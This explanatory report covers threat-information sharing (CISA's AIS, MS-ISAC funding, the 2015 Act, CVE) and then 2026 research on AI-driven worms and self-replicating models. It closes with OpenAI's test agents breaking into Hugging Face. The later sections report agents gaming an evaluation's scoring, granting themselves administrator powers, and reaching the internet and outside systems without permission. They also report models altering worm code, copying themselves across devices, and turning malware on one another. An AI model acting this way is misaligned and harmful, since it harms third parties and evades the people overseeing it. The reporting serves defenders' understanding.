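The Multi-State ISAC, or MS-ISAC, serves state and local governments. Its staff help a member under attack and then warn the others. According to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), Carlos Kizzee of the MS-ISAC told county officials in October 2026 that his colleagues were dealing with a threat that seemed new at one member and wanted to alert all members immediately.

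Britain's government launched its own platform, the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership, in 2013. Hutchins checked it on the day of WannaCry, and its posts, written by people, gave him a picture of the attack that a list of malicious addresses would not have.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection to companies that share warnings. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has run an automatic exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. In August 2021 CISA added the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which its staff and large technology and security companies plan for emergencies and respond to them together. The collaborative was meant to put government officials and company engineers in touch before an outbreak.

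The Collaborative has had mixed reviews. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* reports that unnamed participants complained to Politico of mismanagement, slow responses to their tips and too few technical experts. It adds that an advisory committee then demanded changes. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but the committee took them seriously. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had since sharply shrunk CISA and reorganised its partnership programmes, and that many state and local officials were unsure how much they could rely on the agency.

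### What the 2015 Act protects

Company lawyers once had several reasons to advise keeping quiet about an attack. Customers might sue over the monitoring that had detected it. Regulators might treat competitors who shared information about attacks as colluding, and a journalist might use a freedom of information request to obtain anything the company told the government.

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private party for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving a warning, if the party followed the 2015 Act's rules. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* adds an exemption from antitrust law. The Act also exempts shared warnings from disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

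The Act does not require companies to share information, or to pass on or act on warnings they receive. The Act therefore could not have solved the problem NHS Digital had in 2017, when it told hospitals to install a patch and many did not. CISA can give orders only to civilian federal agencies. In June 2026 it told them to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

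The people who fought the 1988 Morris worm asked for a Good Samaritan exemption for anyone who issued a repair in good faith. The protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is narrower. A company can describe a defence to others without fear of a lawsuit, but it may use that defence only on its own computers or on those of an owner who has agreed in writing.

### How one warning travels

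Suppose that an engineer at an electricity company finds malware contacting an unfamiliar domain. The domain is what AIS calls an indicator, a technical sign that an attack is coming or has already happened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) describe how a warning about it can reach other companies:

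1. The company checks the indicator for personal information and removes any it finds.
2. It sends the indicator to CISA through its own AIS server, or gives it to its industry's sharing body, which can submit it instead.
3. CISA places it in one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is for every participant, and one is for outside organisations that have signed a closer agreement with CISA.
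4. CISA's server sends it to the participants' servers, which can pass it straight to their security equipment.

Automated sharing can deliver a warning well within the doubling time of a worm like Code Red, because no person has to read it at the receiving end. But if the warning contains only a domain name, the receiving machine has no information about why the name matters. Blocking the domain is usually the right response, but WannaCry was an exception because the worm stopped if it could reach its domain. If a company had shared that domain as an ordinary malicious address on the afternoon of 12 May, a fast and widely used exchange could have removed this protection from many networks at once. For several hours nobody could have attached an instruction not to block the domain, because nobody knew what it did.

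CISA also needs a company's consent before it tells other federal agencies who sent an indicator. This makes companies more willing to share, but recipients may struggle to tell whether two matching warnings come from separate discoveries or the same one.

### What the audits found

Participation in AIS peaked in 2020. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit in September 2024 and another a year later, and the second gives these figures:

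| Year | Participants | Of these, outside the federal government | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The 2024 audit covered the collapse in 2022. The Record reports that the number of indicators had dropped by 93 percent in two years, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about transferring its data. CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants and had stopped promoting AIS in May 2022. The auditors never found out why it stopped. One major organisation discovered the service only through its own research. CISA could not tell the auditors what AIS cost.

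The DHS Office of Inspector General traced the 2024 recovery to a single private security platform that joined in March. The platform supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. It added more than four million to each, so all other contributors together supplied at most about 2.3 million. The platform presumably put many of the same indicators into both collections, in which case the 2024 total counts them twice.

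AIS could share many indicators and still not be useful, since ten million stale addresses are worth less than one accurate warning about a new worm. An earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed Improve Information Sharing under Cybersecurity Act 2015*, found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The participants auditors interviewed in 2025 called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave any feedback, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

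The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is more favourable. It combines reviews of seven departments and offices and concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. But much of it concerns whether agencies had suitable policies and classified information correctly, and agencies can do both without stopping an attack. Two of the seven, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, did not use AIS to receive warnings.

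Good evidence on whether members of these bodies suffer fewer or milder attacks is hard to find. Comparing members with non-members would mislead, because organisations that join tend to already have more money and better security staff. The closest evidence from past worms is the finding that national cleanup centres did not detectably speed up Conficker's decline.

### Why companies hold back

Sharing a warning costs the sender something and mostly benefits other people. Let *c* be the cost to the sender, *s* the sender's own benefit, *b* the average benefit to each recipient and *n* the number of recipients. Sharing is worthwhile for the group if

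s + nb > c

but it is worthwhile for the sender only if s > c. As an invented example, suppose that preparing a warning takes $2,000 of an engineer's and a lawyer's time, and saves each of 104 other participants an average of $100. The group gains $10,400, but a sender who gets nothing in return is $2,000 worse off. Each company would rather receive warnings than write them, which economists call the free-rider problem. Adding members raises *n* and therefore the value of each warning, but it gives the sender no additional reason to write one.

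The cost *c* includes more than staff time. A company that admits to an attack may lose customers. Contracts may forbid it from sharing what it knows, as some of the Conficker experts found, and a security firm may give away information it could sell. The 2015 Act reduces only the legal part of *c*. The remaining parts may be one reason AIS never attracted more than 252 non-federal participants, even though joining is free.

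A sharing body can also require members to contribute threat information in order to receive it, as the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, does. This works for companies that produce such information every day, but a small town's water department has little to offer.

In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires certain companies to report serious incidents and ransom payments to CISA. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which the White House was still reviewing in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that these reports will go only from companies to CISA and will cover attacks that have already happened, so they cannot replace a continuous exchange of warnings.

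### An Act with an expiry date

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, when a government shutdown held up its renewal, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that this history makes it hard for companies to plan around the Act. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

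The Act has supporters in both parties and in the Trump administration. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, will not accept a long extension without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes an attempt to bypass his opposition through the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill included a ten-year extension. In the first week of December, the Act had a few days left to run.

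The two lapses gave some evidence of how much the Act matters. Computer Weekly judged that the first had little effect on sharing, and Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". Congressional Research Service analysts still warned in May 2026 that private exchanges of information might collapse without the Act.

The test was weak because many companies probably expected Congress to renew the Act, and the February extension did apply retroactively to 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started to share. That would make sense, because existing members already know and trust one another, while a newcomer has to ask its lawyers first. GAO reported in November that doubts about liability also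 make companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, which the Act does not mention.

### Who pays

Services that protect everybody have their own free-rider problem, since each organisation that benefits can leave the others to pay. Three such services have lost their main funder.

For years, Cisco paid most of the costs of Shadowserver, the nonprofit that runs sinkholes, and housed its servers. In early 2020, Cisco told Shadowserver that this support would end. Shadowserver had a few months to move its equipment to a new data centre and had to raise the money by public appeal. It survived with help from Trend Micro and other donors, and was still taking part in operations against botnets in 2026. If the appeal had failed, national response teams would have lost their free daily lists of infected machines, and somebody would have had to take over Shadowserver's sinkholes to stop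 criminals from recovering the botnets.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue depends on one US government agency, CISA. The programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a company reading two warnings can tell whether they concern the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs it under a contract with the government. On 15 April 2025, a letter became public in which MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it at the last moment, for eleven months.

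The catalogue continued after that extension ended. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* still names MITRE as the programme's secretariat and CISA as its sponsor. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's responsibility into law (2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). DiMolfetta also reported that officials worried rigid rules would make the programme harder to adapt (2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

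Attention has since moved to the quality of CVE entries, because their number is growing fast. In September, CISA published a plan for improving them, though Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, covers a new framework for the programme in November. NIST used to add details such as severity to the entries but now does so for only some of them. Daniel blames a shortage of staff and money.

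The MS-ISAC lost its federal funding in 2025. CISA cut $10 million, about half of the organisation's budget, in March, and the National Association of Counties reports that the rest of the federal money ended in September. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) describes a failed campaign to renew it. Membership had been free, but the MS-ISAC's parent, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, began charging fees on 1 October.

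On the day the funding ended, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state. By June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, it had 5,618, including only 21 states. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the money. However, the MS-ISAC still collected data from about 400,000 computers and other devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. The cut therefore mainly reduced the number of places that receive the warnings, and those least able to pay included small jurisdictions.

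Some federal support may return. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner, and the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that states and localities can now spend federal cybersecurity grants on fees. In November 2026 the MS-ISAC still used the membership model, and sixteen states were paying for all their local governments.

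The MS-ISAC's whole budget was about $20 million a year, much less than the estimated £92 million that WannaCry cost the NHS. Nobody has measured how many attacks the MS-ISAC prevents, so this comparison does not prove that the money was well spent. Because the MS-ISAC has lost members, researchers could now do a better study than any so far by comparing towns in states that kept paying for everyone with similar towns in states that left.

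### The arrest of Marcus Hutchins

On 2 August 2017, less than three months after WannaCry, FBI agents arrested Hutchins at Las Vegas airport as he was about to fly home from a security conference. In charges unrelated to WannaCry, prosecutors accused him of writing Kronos, a program that stole people's bank logins, and of helping to sell it. They later added charges over UPAS Kit, an older program.

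Hutchins pleaded guilty to two counts in April 2019. In July a federal judge in Milwaukee sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release. The judge gave weight to his later work against malware. For most of the two years between his arrest and sentencing, Hutchins had been unable to go home to Britain.

Registering an unowned domain was lawful and nobody charged Hutchins for it, so his case does not show that helping is legally dangerous, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The case is more relevant to who should be allowed to help. An organisation that vetted its members strictly and knew about Kronos would probably have turned him away. The skills needed to analyse malware overlap with those needed to write it, so strict vetting will exclude some capable people, but loose vetting may admit someone who passes the defenders' plans to an attacker. The Conficker group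 had the same difficulty when it admitted people through personal connections.

### What helpers may do

The law treats helpers very differently depending on whether they entered someone else's computer. In the United States, the main criminal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. A jury convicted Robert Morris under it in 1990.

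| What the helper does | Example | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registers an unowned domain | Hutchins | Generally lawful |
| Shares a warning | Members of an ISAC | Protected from lawsuits while the 2015 Act is in force |
| Publishes a repair for owners to install | Bostic, Serper | Generally lawful, but the author might be sued if it does damage |
| Tests another person's system for flaws | Independent researchers | Federal prosecutors should not bring charges if the research is in good faith |
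| Repairs other people's computers uninvited | Welchia's author | A crime, unless a court has authorised it |

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The policy covers a person who enters a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make that kind of system safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify.

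This protection is useful but insecure. A later administration can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. It also does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing a researcher.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act, passed in 1990, also prohibits unauthorised access, and it includes no defence for people acting in the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for years to add one. They argue that the Act was written before their profession took its present form and that it deters researchers from examining systems that criminals examine freely. The government began a review of the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws and keep within certain safeguards.

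The main argument for such protection is that it saves time. A researcher who has to consult a lawyer before examining a suspicious server may lose hours, during which a worm like WannaCry can infect many more machines. Fear of prosecution also restrains law-abiding researchers while having little effect on attackers, who are already breaking the law.

A good-faith defence might protect vigilantes, because anyone caught inside another person's computer could claim to have been helping. Sincere helpers can also do harm through actions that seem sensible. If WannaCry's check had worked the other way round, Hutchins would have locked people's files by registering the domain. A helper who hurried to remove the tokens stolen by the second Shai-Hulud worm could have caused the worm to delete files.

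The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, proposed in the US Congress in 2017, would have gone much further than protecting researchers. It would have let victims enter an attacker's computer in some circumstances after telling the FBI, but it never became law. Attackers usually work through machines they have taken over from other people, so a company that struck back could easily have damaged another victim's system.

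The 2015 Act's requirement of consent is a reasonable limit. It leaves people free to warn others, publish repairs and register unowned domains, which is nearly everything that the successful helpers did, and it rules out worms like Welchia. But owners who cannot be reached never give consent, and their machines keep attacking other people's. The FBI's deletion of Qakbot in 2023 is a possible model for dealing with those machines, because a judge approved the operation beforehand and the FBI was answerable for any damage. Such operations are too slow for the first afternoon of an outbreak, but they would suit the cleanup that the Conficker volunteers could not manage.

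## Worms driven by AI models: what experiments in 2026 show about stopping them

In 2026 researchers tested worms that use an AI model to work out how to enter each machine. These worms were slow, and a court order might come in time to help against a worm that takes weeks to spread, though it comes too late for one that finds most of its victims in an afternoon. But the tested worms also lacked most of the chokepoints that people had used to stop earlier outbreaks.

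Whether a company can cut a worm off from its AI model depends on where the model runs. If the worm sends questions to a commercial model, the company that operates the model can close the account. But a worm can instead carry an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Those files consist mainly of the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and the developer cannot withdraw them once they are on a captured machine.

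### Fifteen runs on a closed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of a worm that carries its own AI model. The team, from Toronto, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, built a virtual network of 33 machines, cut off from the internet, and planted at least one flaw in each. Some flaws were well-known software bugs, including the one WannaCry exploited, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. In each of the 15 runs, the worm started on one machine with no information about the others, and nobody intervened for seven days.

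On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and put a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper says that it took control of 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3.)

Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine worked. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. These failures did little to limit the worm's spread, because other copies later returned to the same machines. Even so, about ten machines were still not under its control at the end of the week.

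In the main runs, the worm's AI model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs, the chips that handle the heavy arithmetic such a model requires, instead of on captured machines. In a separate test, the worm tried to set up the model on captured machines that had a GPU and succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Each part worked on its own, but no single run showed a worm that relied entirely on captured machines.

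### Why one patch is not enough

Code Red exploited a single flaw, so patching that flaw protected a server from it. A worm driven by an AI model can search each machine for weaknesses and infect any machine that has one the model can exploit. If the researchers had patched WannaCry's flaw everywhere on their network, they would have protected only the machines that had no other weakness.

Something similar is true of a single machine. If it has *k* separate weaknesses, and the worm can exploit each with probability *e*, the chance that the worm gets in is

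1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

As a rough example, if *e* is the 44 percent success rate and the machine has five weaknesses, the worm gets in 94 percent of the time. Patching one weakness lowers this to 90 percent and patching four lowers it to 44 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. A software company cannot patch some weaknesses, such as a badly chosen password.

Three additional machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given public descriptions of these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm could exploit new flaws within hours of their publication, before most owners have installed a patch. The trials show that the worm could use new flaws, but not how soon. Even a much slower worm would find many vulnerable machines, though, since many owners had left the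 flaw that WannaCry exploited unpatched for two months.

### What is left to switch off

Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of control whose removal would halt it. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to infected machines that have one, and if one of those disappears, the queries go to another. Surviving copies can also reinfect cleaned machines.

| Chokepoint | Earlier worms | The Toronto worm |
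|---|---|---|
| Flaw | One patch kept out Code Red or WannaCry | A patch closes one route among many |
| Port | Many networks blocked Slammer's port within an hour | It attacks many services, so no one port is enough |
| Domain | Registering a name disarmed most new copies of WannaCry | It does not depend on one |
| Server | Botnet operators need a command-and-control server | Other captured machines take over |
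| Worm's own code | Researchers found kill switches in several worms | The model sometimes changes the code |

The last row matters for luck because on several occasions the model altered the worm's own program after a failed attempt. For this reason, the researchers put their safety controls outside the machines it could reach. A kill switch that somebody finds in one copy might also be missing from another. A person had to repair Code Red's random number generator, but a worm that can diagnose its own failures might fix some of its author's mistakes without help. The model also introduces errors, such as the faulty code in the trials, but these vary between attempts, so they are less likely to cripple every copy.

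Without access to a GPU, the worm's copies would have no model to consult, so the claim that nothing can be switched off goes a little too far. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, and the model needed one with 80 gigabytes of memory. A company's staff can usually locate such expensive equipment, so they could isolate those machines first and stop the others from contacting GPUs outside the company. Guan and colleagues reply in effect that suitable chips have shipped in the millions, and a worm that had already spread elsewhere would have other GPUs to use. The defence will also weaken as ordinary computers become able to run such models.

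Attacks that rely on commercial models have a clearer weak point, because the companies that run the models can cut off access. In May, Euronews (2026) reported tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, in which commercial models tried to install the files of Qwen, an open-weight model, on another server. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Anthropic or OpenAI could stop this sort of attack by closing the account that directs it, but only before the first Qwen copy can carry on by itself. According to the Toronto paper, a future worm might also steal other customers' access to commercial models. The companies could cancel that access too, once they noticed the theft.

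### Television boxes and emulated machines

A worm that needed data-centre chips could run in only a limited number of places. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published research into whether a worm could run on much cheaper devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, where there is no central point to shut off.

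In one experiment, researchers split a version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for one box to hold the model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of text often shorter than a word) a second, so a 400-token answer would take 17 minutes.

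The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times for each target. At the boxes' speed, 300 answers of 400 tokens would take three and a half days, not counting the time to process the model's instructions. This rough figure combines two different experiments, but it is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a worm would take days to double. Growth could be even slower, because the worm would have to capture fifteen more boxes before it could run a second copy of the model.

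*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that the people who ran this experiment had also set up the model on the boxes themselves. It relays their comparison with Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap boxes and routers. In groups of fifteen, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Their combined output would equal that of only about 40 high-end GPUs, but they would be harder to shut down because they would be spread across people's homes instead of sitting in one building.

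Zhou and Freeman separately tested the copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They started a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

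But GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. Disconnecting that server would have ended the outbreak, so the one fully successful test had the kind of off switch that, according to the warning, would be missing. A worm without that off switch would need a model that could both fit on the devices and direct the copying, and the small models could not yet combine the steps.

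Small models were fairly close. One with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan writes that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at this task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate, though they call that date a rough estimate.

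In early December that deadline was still a few weeks away, so it was too soon to call the forecast wrong. For the forecast to come true, a model of that size would have to complete the same eight-machine test, and none in the October results had. Even then, a model of 30 billion parameters would not fit on a single television box.

In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes a model small enough to fit on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model, which had one billion parameters, a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A single evening's trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model this small is some way from being able to run a worm.

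### Were the tests too easy?

The eight emulated machines had an open port that required no login. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to this and to the researchers' use of software that launched the programs and instructed them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes.

Kurtzer is right that the test shows nothing about breaking in. Zhou and Freeman accept this, calling the result an upper bound and writing, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But breaking into cheap devices is evidently not very hard, since Kimwolf's operators did it two million times. The Toronto worm also had to break into every machine it captured, but it did so using expensive chips. The Anthropic test used weak devices and required no break-ins. Neither experiment combined break-ins with cheap hardware,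 the case that would worry defenders most.

The instruction to spread matters less than it may seem, since Code Red also spread only because somebody wrote it to, and it still harmed people. Kurtzer's point is stronger against the fear that an AI model might start spreading on its own initiative, though there is a little evidence on this from another Anthropic experiment. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes how three copies of Claude, each assigned to translate the same program into a different programming language, released self-copying malware against one another. Each copy was running on a virtual machine that the researchers had given it, so this was not an escape from the laboratory. In July, however, OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company during a test.

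The Toronto network was also easier for a worm to spread through than a real one. Every machine had a flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was monitoring the network. If a worm spends as long on a secure machine as on a vulnerable one, and only one machine in five is vulnerable, each capture takes five times as long and a doubling time of three days becomes fifteen. A worm that gave up quickly on hard targets would be slowed less. On a real network, defenders might well have noticed the prototype, because it made unusual connections and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. The researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding, but a criminal would have no reason to accept that limit.

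Experts who spoke to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that a model could move unnoticed, since sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. This is a good objection to worms that carry the largest models. Smaller ones are far lighter. The size of a model's files in bytes is at least

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

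so 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each take up 4 gigabytes. (Real files are bigger. Saxton's took 768 megabytes where the formula gives 500.) That is still more than ten million times the size of Slammer, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second could send it in 27 minutes, which is nothing to a worm that needs days for each victim. A company that monitors its network would have a fair chance of seeing the transfer. Hardly anyone monitors a television box.

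Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could avoid sending the files by downloading them again from a public website on each new machine. This would give the website's owner a chance to block the worm, much as GitHub had with Shai-Hulud. The owner could withdraw the model or refuse suspicious downloads. Either step would inconvenience some legitimate users, and popular models usually have copies on other sites.

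### Seventeen doublings

A worm that starts on one machine needs about 17 doublings (log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6) to reach 100,000. The table assumes that each worm keeps its early growth rate throughout, which real worms do not. The three days in the last row are one reading of Zhou and Freeman's "days".

| Worm | Doubling time | Time to reach 100,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | About 2 minutes 20 seconds |
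| Code Red | 23 minutes | About 6 hours 20 minutes |
| WannaCry, fast estimate | 1 hour | About 17 hours |
| AI-driven worm, assumed | 3 days | About 50 days |

The last row is the least certain. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network, and at first it captured roughly the same number of machines each day instead of doubling its total. A network of 33 machines is too small to show what would happen among millions.

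If the estimate is about right, the luck of having somebody like Hutchins at his desk rather than out at lunch would matter much less. An hour's delay in stopping Code Red could multiply the number of infected machines by six, but at one doubling every three days, an hour adds 1 percent.

But fifty days is not long for an organised response. Conficker's defenders reached their agreement in Atlanta ten weeks after the worm began looking for its daily domains. In ten weeks, a worm that doubled every three days could spread from one machine to about ten million, if it found that many targets. The fifty days also start at the worm's release, and people may not notice it for a while. After five weeks it would be on only about 3,000 machines, scattered among many owners, and fifteen days later on 100,000.

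To make the outbreak shrink, defenders would have to clean or disconnect machines faster than the worm infected new ones. A doubling time of three days means that each infected machine infects ρ = 0.69/3 = 0.23 others a day. By the formula used for Shai-Hulud, R = ρτ, R then falls below 1 only if τ, the average time a machine stays infected, is less than 4.3 days. In the median country, Conficker infections took a year and a half to halve. A worm's slow spread therefore does little to protect neglected machines, although it helps owners who respond within days.

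### Isolating, revoking and patching

Isolating machines is probably the best of the remaining defences, because it works without anyone knowing which flaw the worm will use next. Every machine on the Toronto network could reach every other. If the researchers had divided the network into three groups of eleven with no connections between them, a worm that started in one group could have captured at most ten more machines. Companies need some connections between groups, but Guan and colleagues, answering questions about their paper, say that even basic divisions would substantially limit the worm. A household can put a television box on a separate network from its computers, and an internet provider can disconnect a customer whose devices are attacking others.

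Defenders can also revoke credentials, which means cancelling stolen passwords and access keys, without knowing what the worm will do next. Changing a stolen password makes it useless to every copy of the worm at once. But defenders have to act quickly, and about half of the cloud keys that Shai-Hulud stole in November 2025 still worked a month later, far longer than the 4.3 days in the example above.

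Patching is still worthwhile, even though no single patch will stop the worm. Each patch removes one way in, and an owner who keeps everything up to date may leave the worm with none. A well-run company can realistically do this, but it is much less realistic for the owner of an off-brand television box whose maker seldom or never issues updates.

All three measures are the responsibility of whoever owns the machines, the network or the accounts. None would let an outsider disarm most copies of a worm, as registering a domain for £8.50 did with WannaCry, and machines that nobody looks after could stay infected for years. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

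Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype for defence, so that it finds and patches weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. On a company's own network, with its consent, this would be a faster version of an ordinary security test. If it were released onto other people's machines, it would be a worm like Welchia, and its makers would be even less able than Welchia's author to predict what it would do on each one.

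## AI agents in outside systems, 2026: who noticed and who had to act

The worms in those experiments attacked only machines that researchers had set up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days without knowing whose they were. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

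The agents did not copy the models that ran them, so this was not a worm outbreak. The models stayed on OpenAI's servers. This should have been an easy kind of AI emergency to handle, because one company could have ended it by stopping its own test.

### The July intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also sold to customers, could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent worked alone on a task in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible.

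Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not provided. Some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

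| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board, but staff on call see no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
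| 11 July | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face and begin running commands on its machines |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same attack |
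| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real signs of trouble from daily noise. But more than six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen the behaviour that led to it.

On 27 June, responders traced suspicious scanning of the research network to ExploitGym and saw that agents were leaving one another messages, but nobody stopped the test. More seriously, they found on 5 July that agents had given themselves administrator powers over an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and cancelled the agents' credentials, but the agents reached the internet again within two days of the rebuilt version going online. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand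 the significance of the message board at the time.

The alarms worked and people responded to them, but OpenAI had no rule that strange behavior by agents was in itself a reason to halt research. The responders closed the holes they found, as they would have after an ordinary break-in, and then let the same kind of agents try again.

### What ended it

METR found that a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that its analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an unrelated process probably killed them, because they had not been discussing an approaching limit on their run time. METR did not check the ends of their records to confirm this.

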